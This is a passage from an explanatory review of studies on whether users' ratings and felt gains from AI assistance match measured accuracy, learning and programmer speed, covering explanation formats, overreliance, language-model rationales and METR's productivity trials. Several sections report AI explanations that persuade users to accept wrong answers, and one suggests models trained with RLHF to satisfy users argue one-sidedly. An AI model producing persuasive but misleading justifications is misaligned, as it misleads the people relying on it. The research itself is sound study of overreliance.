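In the example, acceptance of right answers rises by 7.1 percentage points and acceptance of wrong answers by 16.7, so the change in accuracy is 0.7 × 7.1 − 0.3 × 16.7, or zero. Acceptance of wrong answers has to rise more to cancel the benefit because there are fewer wrong answers. It must rise 2.3 times as much if the AI is 70% accurate, and 5.25 times as much if the AI is 84% accurate, like the one that judged beer reviews.

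If explanations make people equally more likely to accept an AI's correct and incorrect advice, accuracy goes up when the AI is usually right. With an AI that is right in 70 of 100 cases, a ten-point rise in both acceptance rates gives 7 − 3 = 4 more correct decisions, although people have become no better at telling good advice from bad. Schoeffer and colleagues therefore warn against judging an explanation by accuracy alone. Persuading people to accept advice helps more often as AIs become more accurate, but someone who accepts everything can never do better than the AI.

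When a question has several possible answers, accepting wrong advice costs less, because people who reject it may still choose another wrong answer.

### Making people think before they see the advice

If people accept wrong advice because they don't examine it, designers can try to make them think first. Doctors already use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose, and psychologists call these cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with an AI that gave explanations. One made people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, then let them change their answer. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button.

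The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. On those questions, people who got ordinary explanations accepted the AI's choice 64% of the time and found the right ingredient 8% of the time. People using the forcing designs accepted the AI's choice 48% of the time and found the right ingredient 27% of the time. Unaided people found it 49% of the time, so the forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost with ordinary explanations.

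Forcing did not improve total accuracy over ordinary explanations. People got both the ingredient and the replacement right 35% of the time with ordinary explanations, 33% with forcing and 17% unaided. The averages for the first step imply that when the AI was right, people found the ingredient about 72% of the time with ordinary explanations and about 67% with forcing. It seems that the forcing designs made people reject good advice as well as bad, so their gains and losses roughly cancelled.

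The averages only partly support the further statement in the paper's abstract that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. People found the forcing designs significantly more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but trust (3.72 against 3.91) and wanting to use the system frequently (3.62 against 3.78) did not differ significantly. The three forcing designs also did not differ significantly from one another in ratings or performance, so the data can't show that the most effective one was the least popular.

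The claim rests mainly on correlations. Higher trust and preference were correlated with worse performance on the questions where the AI was wrong. This reflects differences between users as much as between designs, since people inclined to trust an AI may follow its bad advice with any interface.

People who enjoy effortful thinking gained more fully correct answers from forcing when the AI was wrong, but they also liked it less. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos split participants in half by "need for cognition", a personality measure of how much someone enjoys such thinking. In the half who enjoyed it more, forcing lowered trust from 3.89 to 3.56 and preference from 3.75 to 3.44, but raised fully correct answers from 2% to 11% when the AI was wrong. In the other half, ratings did not change significantly, and fully correct answers rose only from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. The easier step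 of finding the right ingredient improved about equally in both halves, from 8% to 29% in the first and from 9% to 26% in the second.

Neither half became more accurate overall, so a developer who dropped the forcing designs because of the ratings would have lost no accuracy here. The decision would matter more where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, as with a potentially dangerous drug. The ratings did match accuracy in the coarser comparison between working with and without AI. People preferred using either kind of AI to working without one (3.13), and they were about twice as accurate with it.

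### When errors are cheap to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that the many null results arise because people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of getting it right. Reading an AI's argument about a passage can take as much effort as answering the question from the passage itself. Checking the estimated calories of each ingredient can be as hard as estimating the calories of the whole meal. When an explanation takes that much effort to check, people have little reason to check it, so they either accept the answer or ignore the AI. Consistent with this, hardly anyone who answered the logic questions in Bansal and colleagues' study reported using the explanations to check the AI's reasoning.

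Five experiments with 731 people tested this account, using mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path, which ran through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. On mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, the highlighted path did not reduce overreliance. On mazes of 50 by 50, which are laborious to solve by eye, it reduced overreliance, and people's accuracy rose.

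In further experiments, highlighted paths reduced overreliance more than written directions such as "left, up, right", which took more effort to check because people had to trace them through the maze. Overreliance also fell when the researchers paid more for correct answers.

The last experiment measured how much money explanations were worth to people. People valued explanations more when the mazes were harder and when the explanations were easier to understand, which is also when they did most to prevent overreliance. Here people's judgement of the help matched its benefit, perhaps because they could feel how much work a highlighted path saved them.

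Mazes suit this account unusually well. Vasconcelos and colleagues designed the explanations so that every wrong suggestion contained an error anyone could see, such as a path through a wall. Ordinary explanations may not expose errors so clearly. For example, the words highlighted in a misjudged review may look reasonable. The researchers accept that few people outside a laboratory will solve mazes with an AI.

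Newer evidence shows that explanations can help a little in other tasks. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised appropriate reliance (accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice) by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, with no measurable fall in people's ability to reject wrong advice. Alufaisan and colleagues could have missed benefits this small. But in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by language models raised reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones.

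### Explanations for hospital shift planners

Most of these experiments used online workers with a few dollars at stake. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) instead tested a prototype with 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom were ward managers or assistant ward managers. The prototype suggested six changes to a shift plan, such as giving a nurse a day off, and participants accepted or declined each one. Everyone used both a version that gave only the suggestions and a version that added a short reason, such as "reduction of overstaffing".

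The researchers classified 32 of participants' 49 remarks about the explanations as positive and four as negative. Five participants said the reasons made them more willing to act on the advice. Yet participants accepted about as many suggestions with explanations (4.50 on average) as without (4.44). Their confidence in their decisions was also similar, at 5.75 with explanations and 5.69 without on a seven-point scale.

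Participants' answers to questionnaires on trust and user experience, given after each version, did not differ significantly either. They expressed their approval only in spoken comments, and at least once an interviewer prompted it by asking whether the explanations had helped to improve trust. Three participants had not noticed the explanations at all.

In another part of the study, participants read forecasts of staffing needs and absences. Adding a shaded band to show the forecasts' uncertainty lowered participants' confidence from 5.00 to 3.94. Their confidence was not significantly related to how well they answered questions about the forecasts.

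Sixteen people are too few to rule out a moderate effect of explanations. The researchers also didn't score whether the accepted suggestions improved the shift plan, so the study can't show whether decisions got better or worse. Eye-tracking glasses recorded a change in how people reached their decisions. The typical participant spent 64% of their viewing time on the shift plan with explanations, compared with 71% without them, and spent more of it on the suggestions and reasons. Rollwagen and colleagues think people used the explanations instead of checking for themselves. Some of the change was inevitable because the explained version had more text, but a planner can't tell whether a label like "reduction of overstaffing" is true without looking at the plan.

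## Written explanations from language models: rated helpfulness and undetected errors

The predictive models in those experiments came with explanations in the form of highlighted words, lists of ingredients or short rules. A language model can write several paragraphs in support of its answer, and can write them just as fluently when the answer is wrong. Chatbots often explain their answers unprompted, so a user who rates a chatbot is partly rating its explanations.

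Some models write out a long series of steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally show users only a summary of the trace. A model can also write a justification after it has answered. None of these explanations necessarily describes how the model arrived at its answer.

### Answers that users could not check

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared all three kinds of explanation and a fourth that argued both for and against the answer. They gave problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology to 125 people who had finished secondary school, split into five groups of 25. They wanted people who knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem themselves.

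Each person judged whether an AI's answers to eight problems were correct, earning 25 cents for each correct judgement. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. People also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. In the table, "false trust" is the share of the answers people judged correct that were wrong. It is based on these judgements, not on how much people say they trust the AI.

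| Explanation shown | Rated helpful | Correct judgements | False trust | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (answer only) | – | 53.8% | 47.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 83.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 72.4% | 60.4% | 40.9% | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 64.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% | 66.0% | 51.0% |
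| Full reasoning trace | 56.5% | 60.4% | 41.9% | 75.0% | 54.0% |

People found the one-sided argument helpful more often than any other explanation, but they were worst at spotting wrong answers when they read it, accepting 58% of them. They still made more correct judgements than people who saw only the answer, because they also accepted many more of the right answers. People found the full trace helpful least often, yet it tied for the most correct judgements.

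The high ratings for one-sided arguments are odd given the question people were asked, because a different model wrote those arguments after the first model had answered. They therefore contained no information about how the first model had reached its answer. The traces did come from the model that answered, although they may not faithfully reflect its computation. People who said an explanation "helped me understand" seem to have meant something closer to "made sense to me".

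Palod and colleagues say in their introduction that traces and one-sided arguments increased false trust compared with showing the answer alone, but in their figures false trust was highest in the answer-only group. They suggest that this group knew too little to judge a bare answer, and its rate of 47.3% is close to the 50% that guessing would produce. The one-sided argument instead increased acceptance of answers in general, including wrong ones.

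Each figure for wrong answers accepted also comes from only about 100 judgements, so even the 11-point gap between one-sided and two-sided arguments could be due to chance.

### Arguments for and against the answer

People in the experiment found two-sided explanations helpful 72% of the time, and accepted fewer wrong answers and more right ones than people who saw only the answer. So a format that users like can also help them judge the answers. Cognitive forcing designs, by contrast, reduced overreliance partly by making people do things they found tedious.

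The ratings were also more informative for this format. The next table divides people's judgements by whether they had found the explanation helpful.

| Explanation shown | Correct judgements when rated helpful | Correct judgements when rated unhelpful |
|---|---|---|
| Argument for the answer | 59.6% | 50.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 64.0% | 50.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 57.0% | 58.3% |
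| Full reasoning trace | 55.8% | 66.7% |

People judged more accurately when they were satisfied with a two-sided explanation than when they were not, but less accurately when they were satisfied with a full trace. Both differences could be due to chance, though a plausible explanation for the contrast is that people rated traces as helpful when they found them convincing. They accepted the AI's answer 87% of the time when they found its trace helpful, compared with 36% when they found it unhelpful. The published percentages imply that they accepted about 84% of the wrong answers whose traces they found helpful.

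People who found a two-sided explanation helpful accepted only 60% of the answers overall and about 45% of the wrong ones. Readers can find such an explanation useful because it gives them a reason to reject the answer, which a one-sided argument is not designed to do.

A developer who chose the highest-rated format would still have picked the one-sided argument, by 83% to 72%. Whether that would be a mistake depends on how often the AI is right. The researchers fixed its accuracy at 50%, which favours any format that makes people more sceptical. If people kept accepting right and wrong answers at the rates in the first table, one-sided arguments would produce more correct judgements once the AI was right more than about 64% of the time. If the AI were right 90% of the time, people would judge correctly about 71% of the time with one-sided arguments and 66% with two-sided ones. These estimates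 are rough, because people might become less sceptical of an AI that was usually right. But two-sided explanations make most sense where the AI is unreliable or where accepting a wrong answer would be especially harmful.

Written explanations may also be of little use to people who can check the answer themselves. When participants said they knew the answer immediately, they judged correctly 80% of the time with the AI's answer alone and 62% with arguments on both sides. When they thought they might solve the problem given more time, they were correct 47% of the time with the answer alone and 64% with the arguments. The first comparison is weaker evidence because the researchers deliberately recruited people who would seldom know the answer.

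Palod and colleagues suspect that one-sided explanations are persuasive because developers train language models with RLHF to satisfy users. The experiment doesn't test this, and a simpler explanation is that the researchers instructed the model to argue that the answer was correct.

### More reliance or confidence, without more accuracy

If persuasiveness is the problem, a model told to be more persuasive should do more damage. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* tested this hypothesis, which was set before data collection, with 320 participants who judged either whether a person had a high income or whether a pupil would pass a course. A prediction from the language model GPT-4o appeared alone or with an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The text appeared word by word, as in a chatbot, and participants learned after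 each decision whether they had been right.

The prediction was wrong. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four versions. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with the AI's prediction alone, but the increase tapered off with extremely persuasive explanations, perhaps because the exaggerated language put people off. These explanations also made people much slower to decide.

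The finding mentioned earlier, that explanations raised reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, comes from an analysis the researchers had not planned. The share of people who outperformed the AI was 30% with predictions alone and 31% with neutral explanations, compared with 23% and 24% in the two persuasive versions, but this difference was not significant either.

People tend to like explanations written as narratives. The paper cites an earlier study in which users found a language model's narratives more convincing than the underlying technical explanations in at least 90% of cases. The narratives improved people's understanding of the predictive model but did not change how often they agreed with it.

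Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI's explanation from the effect of its answer by showing them one at a time. Twenty-seven master's students solved visual puzzles by finding the missing panel in a pattern. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, which was either a written rationale or a heat map of the parts of the image that most influenced the model's answer. They could change their answer at each stage.

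| Stage | Correct answers | Mean confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people much more accurate, but only the explanation made them feel more certain, and it did not improve their accuracy. A developer who judged each stage by how sure users felt would have credited the explanation with a benefit that came from the answer.

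Confidence rose by only a fifth of a point, however, and the averages combine written rationales with heat maps. Nobody went through a third stage without an explanation, so some of the increase could have come from looking at the same puzzle for longer.

The two experiments above used tasks with known answers. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested explanations on a decision that organisations have to make. In their field experiment, 228 people made 3,002 decisions about which of 48 entries should go forward in a global health challenge run by MIT Solve, which holds competitions for social innovations. Some worked without AI, some saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject an entry, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. According to the Harvard Business School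 AI Institute, 72 of the participants were experts and 156 were non-expert community screeners, although news coverage has described all 228 as experienced evaluators.

Lane and colleagues first reported that people given AI recommendations, with or without rationales, made better decisions than people without AI, and that rationales increased compliance but did not improve decision quality. Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that a 2026 version of the paper finds that recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not. In both versions, adding rationales brought no improvement over recommendations alone, but the versions differ on whether people given rationales did better than people without AI.

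The extra compliance was mostly with advice to reject an entry. According to a summary of the 2026 paper by the technology company Okoone, evaluators agreed with the AI's recommendation roughly 75% of the time in both AI groups and 54% of the time in the group without AI. Rationales therefore seem to have changed which recommendations people followed more than how many. The rationales made evaluators less likely to advance entries that a panel of four experts would have rejected, but substantially more likely to reject entries that the panel would have advanced.

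Agreement with four experts is a reasonable measure of quality for a first screening, although nobody yet knows which of the innovations will succeed. The experiment is also only indirect evidence about satisfaction, because an evaluator can follow a recommendation without being satisfied with it.

### Confident answers from advice that was wrong by design

An assistant can make people more confident even when it doesn't explain its answers. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Everyone could decline to answer. In four of the experiments, some participants could consult a language model before answering, and in the fifth its advice appeared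 automatically.

The researchers chose questions that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong, because only bad advice can show whether people defer to an AI when they shouldn't. The results therefore don't estimate how accurate people are with a typical assistant. Stronger models, including GPT-5.5, often answered most of the same questions correctly.

In the three experiments that scored accuracy, people who earned nothing extra for being right answered 27.5% of the questions correctly if they had no AI and 9.2% if they had access to it. The decision gain was therefore about −18 percentage points. The AI must have replaced some answers that people would have got right, as well as filling gaps in their knowledge with wrong answers.

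Only one of the experiments measured confidence. On a scale from 0 to 100, people's average confidence in their answers was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. People without AI declined to answer in 17% of their responses, and low confidence in those responses could account for part of the gap. But even if confidence was zero in all of them, the average for the rest would be about 36.

People with AI were also much less likely to say that they didn't know. In the first experiment, they declined to answer 6% of the time, compared with 36% for people without AI. When the advice appeared automatically, the figures were 1% and 35%.

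Paying people for accuracy helped a little. In the experiment that measured confidence, another set of participants gained ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. They asked for advice less often, and those with AI got 17% right, compared with 10% without the incentive. Their confidence was still 73.5, and people with the same incentive but no AI got 33% right.

A confidence of 76 would be about right for someone whose assistant is correct three times out of four, and people probably judged this assistant by their experience of others. The experiments show that nothing in the wrong answers alerted them to the errors. Someone who feels 76% sure of an answer has little reason to give the assistant a thumbs-down unless they later find out that the answer was wrong. This link to satisfaction is an inference, because the researchers asked people how sure they were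 of their answers, not how much they liked the assistant. The researchers also note that nobody has tested whether advice that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers by as much.

### When people preferred the explanations that helped

In some tasks, users gave their highest ratings to the explanations that made them most accurate. In a separate experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 80 students answered questions from a law school admission test. All of them saw the AI's answer, which was right on six questions out of ten. One of the four groups saw only that answer, and each of the other three also saw either a language model's rationale, a human expert's rationale, or the probability the AI gave to each option.

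| Shown with the AI's answer | Correct answers | Mean understanding (1 to 5) | Mean clarity (1 to 5) | Mean trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 48.5% | – | – | – |
| Language model's rationale | 72.5% | 4.40 | 4.40 | 4.45 |
| Expert's rationale | 55.5% | 3.85 | 3.70 | 3.80 |
| Probabilities | 47.0% | 3.26 | 3.74 | 4.00 |

The model's rationale ranked first on every measure, although the differences in trust were not significant. People who saw it accepted 89% of the AI's right answers and replaced 48% of its wrong ones with the correct answer, compared with 63% and 28% for people who saw only the AI's answer. The rationale therefore did more than persuade people to accept more answers. The experiment had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much the help improved decisions overall, but a developer who chose between the formats by their ratings would have chosen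 correctly.

The expert rationales came from the earlier study by Bansal and colleagues, where they produced no significant improvement. The language model's rationales were rated higher for clarity, so they may have done better because they were easier to follow.

In a similar experiment with 100 students and the visual puzzles, no extra information significantly improved on the AI's answer alone, and the students rated the probabilities clearest. Cohen and colleagues suggest several reasons why the model's rationales helped with the verbal questions but not with the puzzles. Written rationales may suit verbal questions better because readers have to translate a written account of a visual puzzle back into shapes. The two experiments also used different models, whose explanations may have differed in quality, so we can't tell from these results which reason mattered.

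Ki, Duh and Carpuat found a partial match between ratings and results in a task that people could not have done well by themselves. In *Should I Share this Translation* (2025), they asked 73 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish to imagine passing on Covid-19 guidance to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. For each of 20 machine translations, people decided whether it was safe to share or needed checking by someone bilingual. They decided first without help and then again with one of four kinds of feedback:

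- Error highlights marked suspect words in the Spanish text.
- A written explanation, from a language model, assessed the quality of the translation.
- A back-translation turned the Spanish into English again.
- A question table listed questions about the original text, with answers taken from the original and from the back-translation.

| Feedback | Correct decisions | Right decisions changed to wrong | Helpfulness (1 to 5) | Trust (1 to 5) | Mental burden (1 to 7) |
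|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 64.7% | 10.0% | 3.83 | 3.89 | 4.94 |
| Written explanation | 69.3% | 13.3% | 4.39 | 4.11 | 4.06 |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% | 4.39 | 4.06 | 4.06 |
| Question table | 76.5% | 7.8% | 4.39 | 4.22 | 4.00 |

Every kind of assistance except the error highlights significantly improved people's decisions over their own first attempts. They also correctly rated the error highlights as the worst. People who can't read Spanish get little help from a highlighted Spanish word, and they presumably noticed this.

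The other three (the question table, the back-translation and the written explanation) tied for the highest helpfulness rating in the results, although the paper's abstract reports that rating for the table alone. Yet people made significantly more correct decisions with the table than with the written explanation, which also led them to abandon right decisions most often. The table did get the highest trust rating, but it was only about a tenth of a point above the written explanation's, with roughly 18 people in each group.

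With the back-translation and the question table, users compare two English texts and draw their own conclusions, so anyone who can read English can see a mismatch. The written explanation gives a verdict on text in a language the user doesn't know, so a wrong verdict reads much like a right one. Its users rated it as highly as people rated the better tools, probably because they had no way of noticing when it was wrong.

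Even experts don't always judge an explanation by the right features. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with AI systems. On some questions, a team gave its own answer, saw two AI answers with explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams did better than either the people or the AI systems alone. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often. But players trusted features that didn't predict whether the AI was right, such as quotations, rather than features that did, such as coherent reasoning and a correct understanding of the question.

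## Students and programmers: felt gains and measured gains

Researchers can use exam marks and task times to find out whether an AI tool helped students or programmers without asking them. These measures are only indirect evidence about decisions. A student who knows more mathematics may make better decisions later, and a programmer who finishes sooner hasn't necessarily made better choices about the code. But AI developers who collect satisfaction ratings assume that people can tell when a tool has helped them, and researchers can use exam marks and task times to check that assumption.

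### Successful practice and worse exams

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a field experiment in mathematics lessons at a large high school in Turkey. The experiment ran in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Over four ninety-minute sessions, one group practised with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, another with a tutor version that had safeguards and gave hints instead of answers, and a third without AI. Everyone then took a test without AI.

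The table converts the percentages in KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* to a scale where the group without AI scores 100.

| | Practice problems solved | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 100 |
| Plain chatbot | 148 | 83 |
| Tutor version | 227 | about 100 |

Pupils did not notice these effects on their exam results. In surveys, those who had used the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those who had used the tutor version thought they had done better on the exam.

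The pupils may have judged their learning by how well the practice had gone. Practice is normally a fair guide, since a pupil who solves the problems alone can probably solve similar ones in the exam, but not when a chatbot supplies part of the solution. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, suggests that pupils used the plain chatbot as a "crutch" during practice and then did worse on their own.

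The group that did best in practice was also the most optimistic about its exam performance, as would be expected if pupils mistook successful practice for learning. But this compares only two groups, and pupils might also have expected a tool called a tutor to help them regardless of how well they did in practice.

The surveys could still have helped the school choose between the two versions. Pupils thought more highly of the tutor version than of the plain chatbot, and it did lead to better exam results. But their opinions were misleading about whether either version was better than practising without AI.

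Other experiments also suggest that the effect depends on how much of the work students hand over. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) report a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where an AI tutor coached students instead of giving them answers. Math achievement rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, and they estimate that a full year of active participation would raise it by 0.14.

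*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports an experiment in which enjoyment and learning rose together. Undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, with or without AI, and then took tests without it. Those who had used AI scored higher, kept a smaller advantage a week later and said they had enjoyed the learning more. They had spent less time writing and more time reading and searching for information. But the gains faded among students who had the AI write for them and remained among those who used it as a tutor. A college that relied on average enjoyment would have been right to allow AI, but it would have missed that whether the gains lasted depended on how students used it.

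Students may not report accurately how they study. Cosyn and Kurd-Misto (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, note that self-report surveys show little change in students' learning habits since chatbots appeared. But in logs from ALEKS, an online mathematics program, they found that college students' time on word problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, fell by 26.9% over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release.

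### Programmers who thought they were faster

Programmers get more direct evidence than students, because they can see whether the code works and how long it took. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested whether they can also tell how much time AI saves them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 open-source developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed AI on some tasks and forbade it on the rest.

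| | Change in task time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured change | +19% |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI therefore took about 119 minutes with it, but developers afterward believed it had taken about 80. The size of the slowdown is uncertain (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), but even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% saving they believed they had made.

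The developers could choose whether to use AI on the tasks where the researchers allowed it. If they had noticed that it was slowing them down, they could have stopped, and most of the slowdown should have disappeared. Screen recordings showed that they used AI on about five in six of those tasks.

AI had saved time in earlier trials. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, asked programmers to build a simple web server, and Becker and colleagues give the saving as 56%. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, estimated a saving of about 21% among 96 Google engineers, with a wide margin of error. METR's developers worked on large, old projects that they knew very well, and AI slowed them more on the kinds of task they had most experience with. Developers who already know where to make a change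 have less to gain from a tool that must first find the place.

### Comparing with an imagined unaided self

To estimate how much time AI saved on a task, a developer has to know how long the task took and how long it would have taken without AI. The developers in METR's study logged the first accurately. Their logged times showed a slowdown of 24%, and the lengths of the screen recordings for the same tasks showed 25%. The developers could also tell long tasks from short ones in advance. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at .64 for tasks with AI and .59 for tasks without it.

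Developers have to imagine how long a task would have taken without AI, because nobody does the same task twice. Each developer could have compared the tasks done with AI to those done without it, but had only about eight of the first and seven of the second. If a developer's task times have a standard deviation of 60% of their average, chance alone would typically make one set look about 30% faster or slower than the other, which is enough to hide a 19% slowdown.

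Chance would not explain why the developers' average estimate was so favourable to AI, since it should have produced errors in both directions. Their expectations probably explain the bias. They had forecast a saving of 24%, and their final estimate was only 4 percentage points lower, although the measured result was 43 points lower. Users who begin with high hopes for an assistant may similarly report that it met them, at least when their experience varies too much for them to tell otherwise.

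Answers to a later survey also suggest that people find it hard to judge how their work would have gone without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed the value of their work. It asked how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI, and also what fraction of the value would have remained. Someone who says that a month's work would have taken two months should also say that half the value would remain. METR had designed the questions to give matching answers, but the answers differed meaningfully. Depending on the wording, the median worker estimated that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

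METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR leans towards the explanation that its staff knew about the 2025 trial and corrected for the error it found, but they may have corrected too much, or AI may help less with their work. If METR's preferred explanation is right, people can make better estimates once they know about the error.

### Less effort as a sign of progress

Developers might also have felt faster because the work was easier. Twenty minutes of checking a chatbot's code may seem shorter to them than fifteen minutes of writing the code themselves. Harvard students similarly felt that they learned more from smooth lectures than from classes in which they struggled.

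METR's evidence on effort is mixed. One developer said working with AI "felt like less effort", another said he hadn't really thought about some of the problems, and a third noticed no difference. When AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the AI's output or doing nothing visible on the screen.

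In the recordings, developers spent about 4% of their time waiting for the AI and 9% reviewing and cleaning up its output. If they had forgotten all of that time, a 119-minute task would have seemed to take about 104 minutes. That is still longer than the 100 minutes it would have taken without AI, and far longer than the 80 minutes their estimates implied. Overlooking the AI's delays and mistakes therefore can't explain most of the error, though ease may have made the rest of the work feel shorter.

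Easier work is also valuable in itself. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, the AI code editor most of them had used during the trial. Becker and colleagues doubt that this was only because the developers misjudged their speed. A developer may reasonably accept slower work if it is less tiring, and a high satisfaction rating would then accurately reflect the reduced effort rather than speed.

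### Later measurements

The 2025 slowdown does not describe current tools well. The developers in METR's study mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and coding agents, which can carry out whole tasks by themselves, have since become much more capable.

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and their tasks now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more). For the new recruits, the estimate was 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Neither result is statistically significant, but METR thinks the true savings were probably larger.

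Enthusiasm for AI had made the experiment hard to run. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, although lower pay than in the first trial may have put some off too. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do unaided. The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks that developers expected AI to help most. As satisfied users become more attached to a tool, this kind of selection makes their claims about it harder to check, whether or not the claims are true. Some developers also worked on other things while an agent ran, which made their time on each task difficult to record.

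Programmers' estimates have become much larger. In METR's 2026 survey, the median worker reported being three times as fast with AI, or taking 67% less time. Part of the gap between speed and value could come from people taking on extra work because AI makes it quick. METR gives the example of a researcher who builds an interactive dashboard that doesn't matter much to the project. It counts as a huge time saving because it would have taken far longer without AI, even though the researcher would never have built it otherwise.

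METR looked closely at the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could examine public results of the work in two cases, and was confident that both people had overstated the gain. But these were the most extreme answers, so they are weak evidence about the typical one. The only study METR knows of that compared programmers' estimates with an experiment on the same people and the same measure is its own 2025 trial of 16 developers. There is no good basis for assuming that today's users overestimate by as much as those developers did.

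Replacing people's estimates of time saved with a machine's still requires estimating how long the work would have taken without AI. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to read 5,305 records of seven staff members' work with a coding agent and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. Comparing these estimates with the time people actually spent gave savings of 1.5 to 13 times, which the author treats as a soft upper limit on the true gain.

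When everyone does the same task, researchers can measure a speed-up without asking participants to imagine how long the work would have taken otherwise. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Everyone had AI, so the pilot compares the two assistants but doesn't measure how much either improved on working alone.

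AI assistance also seems to have had a large effect on research at Anthropic, which develops those two models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, interviews and employee surveys. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. That would be surprising if AI still slowed the company's programmers down.

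Even a programmer who correctly feels faster may not see the whole effect of AI. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms and found that AI made coding more productive, but that not all of the gain reached the firms' software output. With AI agents, colleagues took longer to review code and asked for revisions more often. A programmer's satisfaction rating would leave out the reviewers' extra work.

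### Do programmers prefer the assistants that help them most?

Developers can compare coding assistants by users' ratings or by their behaviour, such as how often programmers accept a suggestion. Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, tested whether either measure identifies the assistants that save the most time. They gave 243 people, mostly computer science students, 35 minutes to complete as many short programming tasks as they could. One group worked without AI. Each other group used a single language model, which either completed their code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window.

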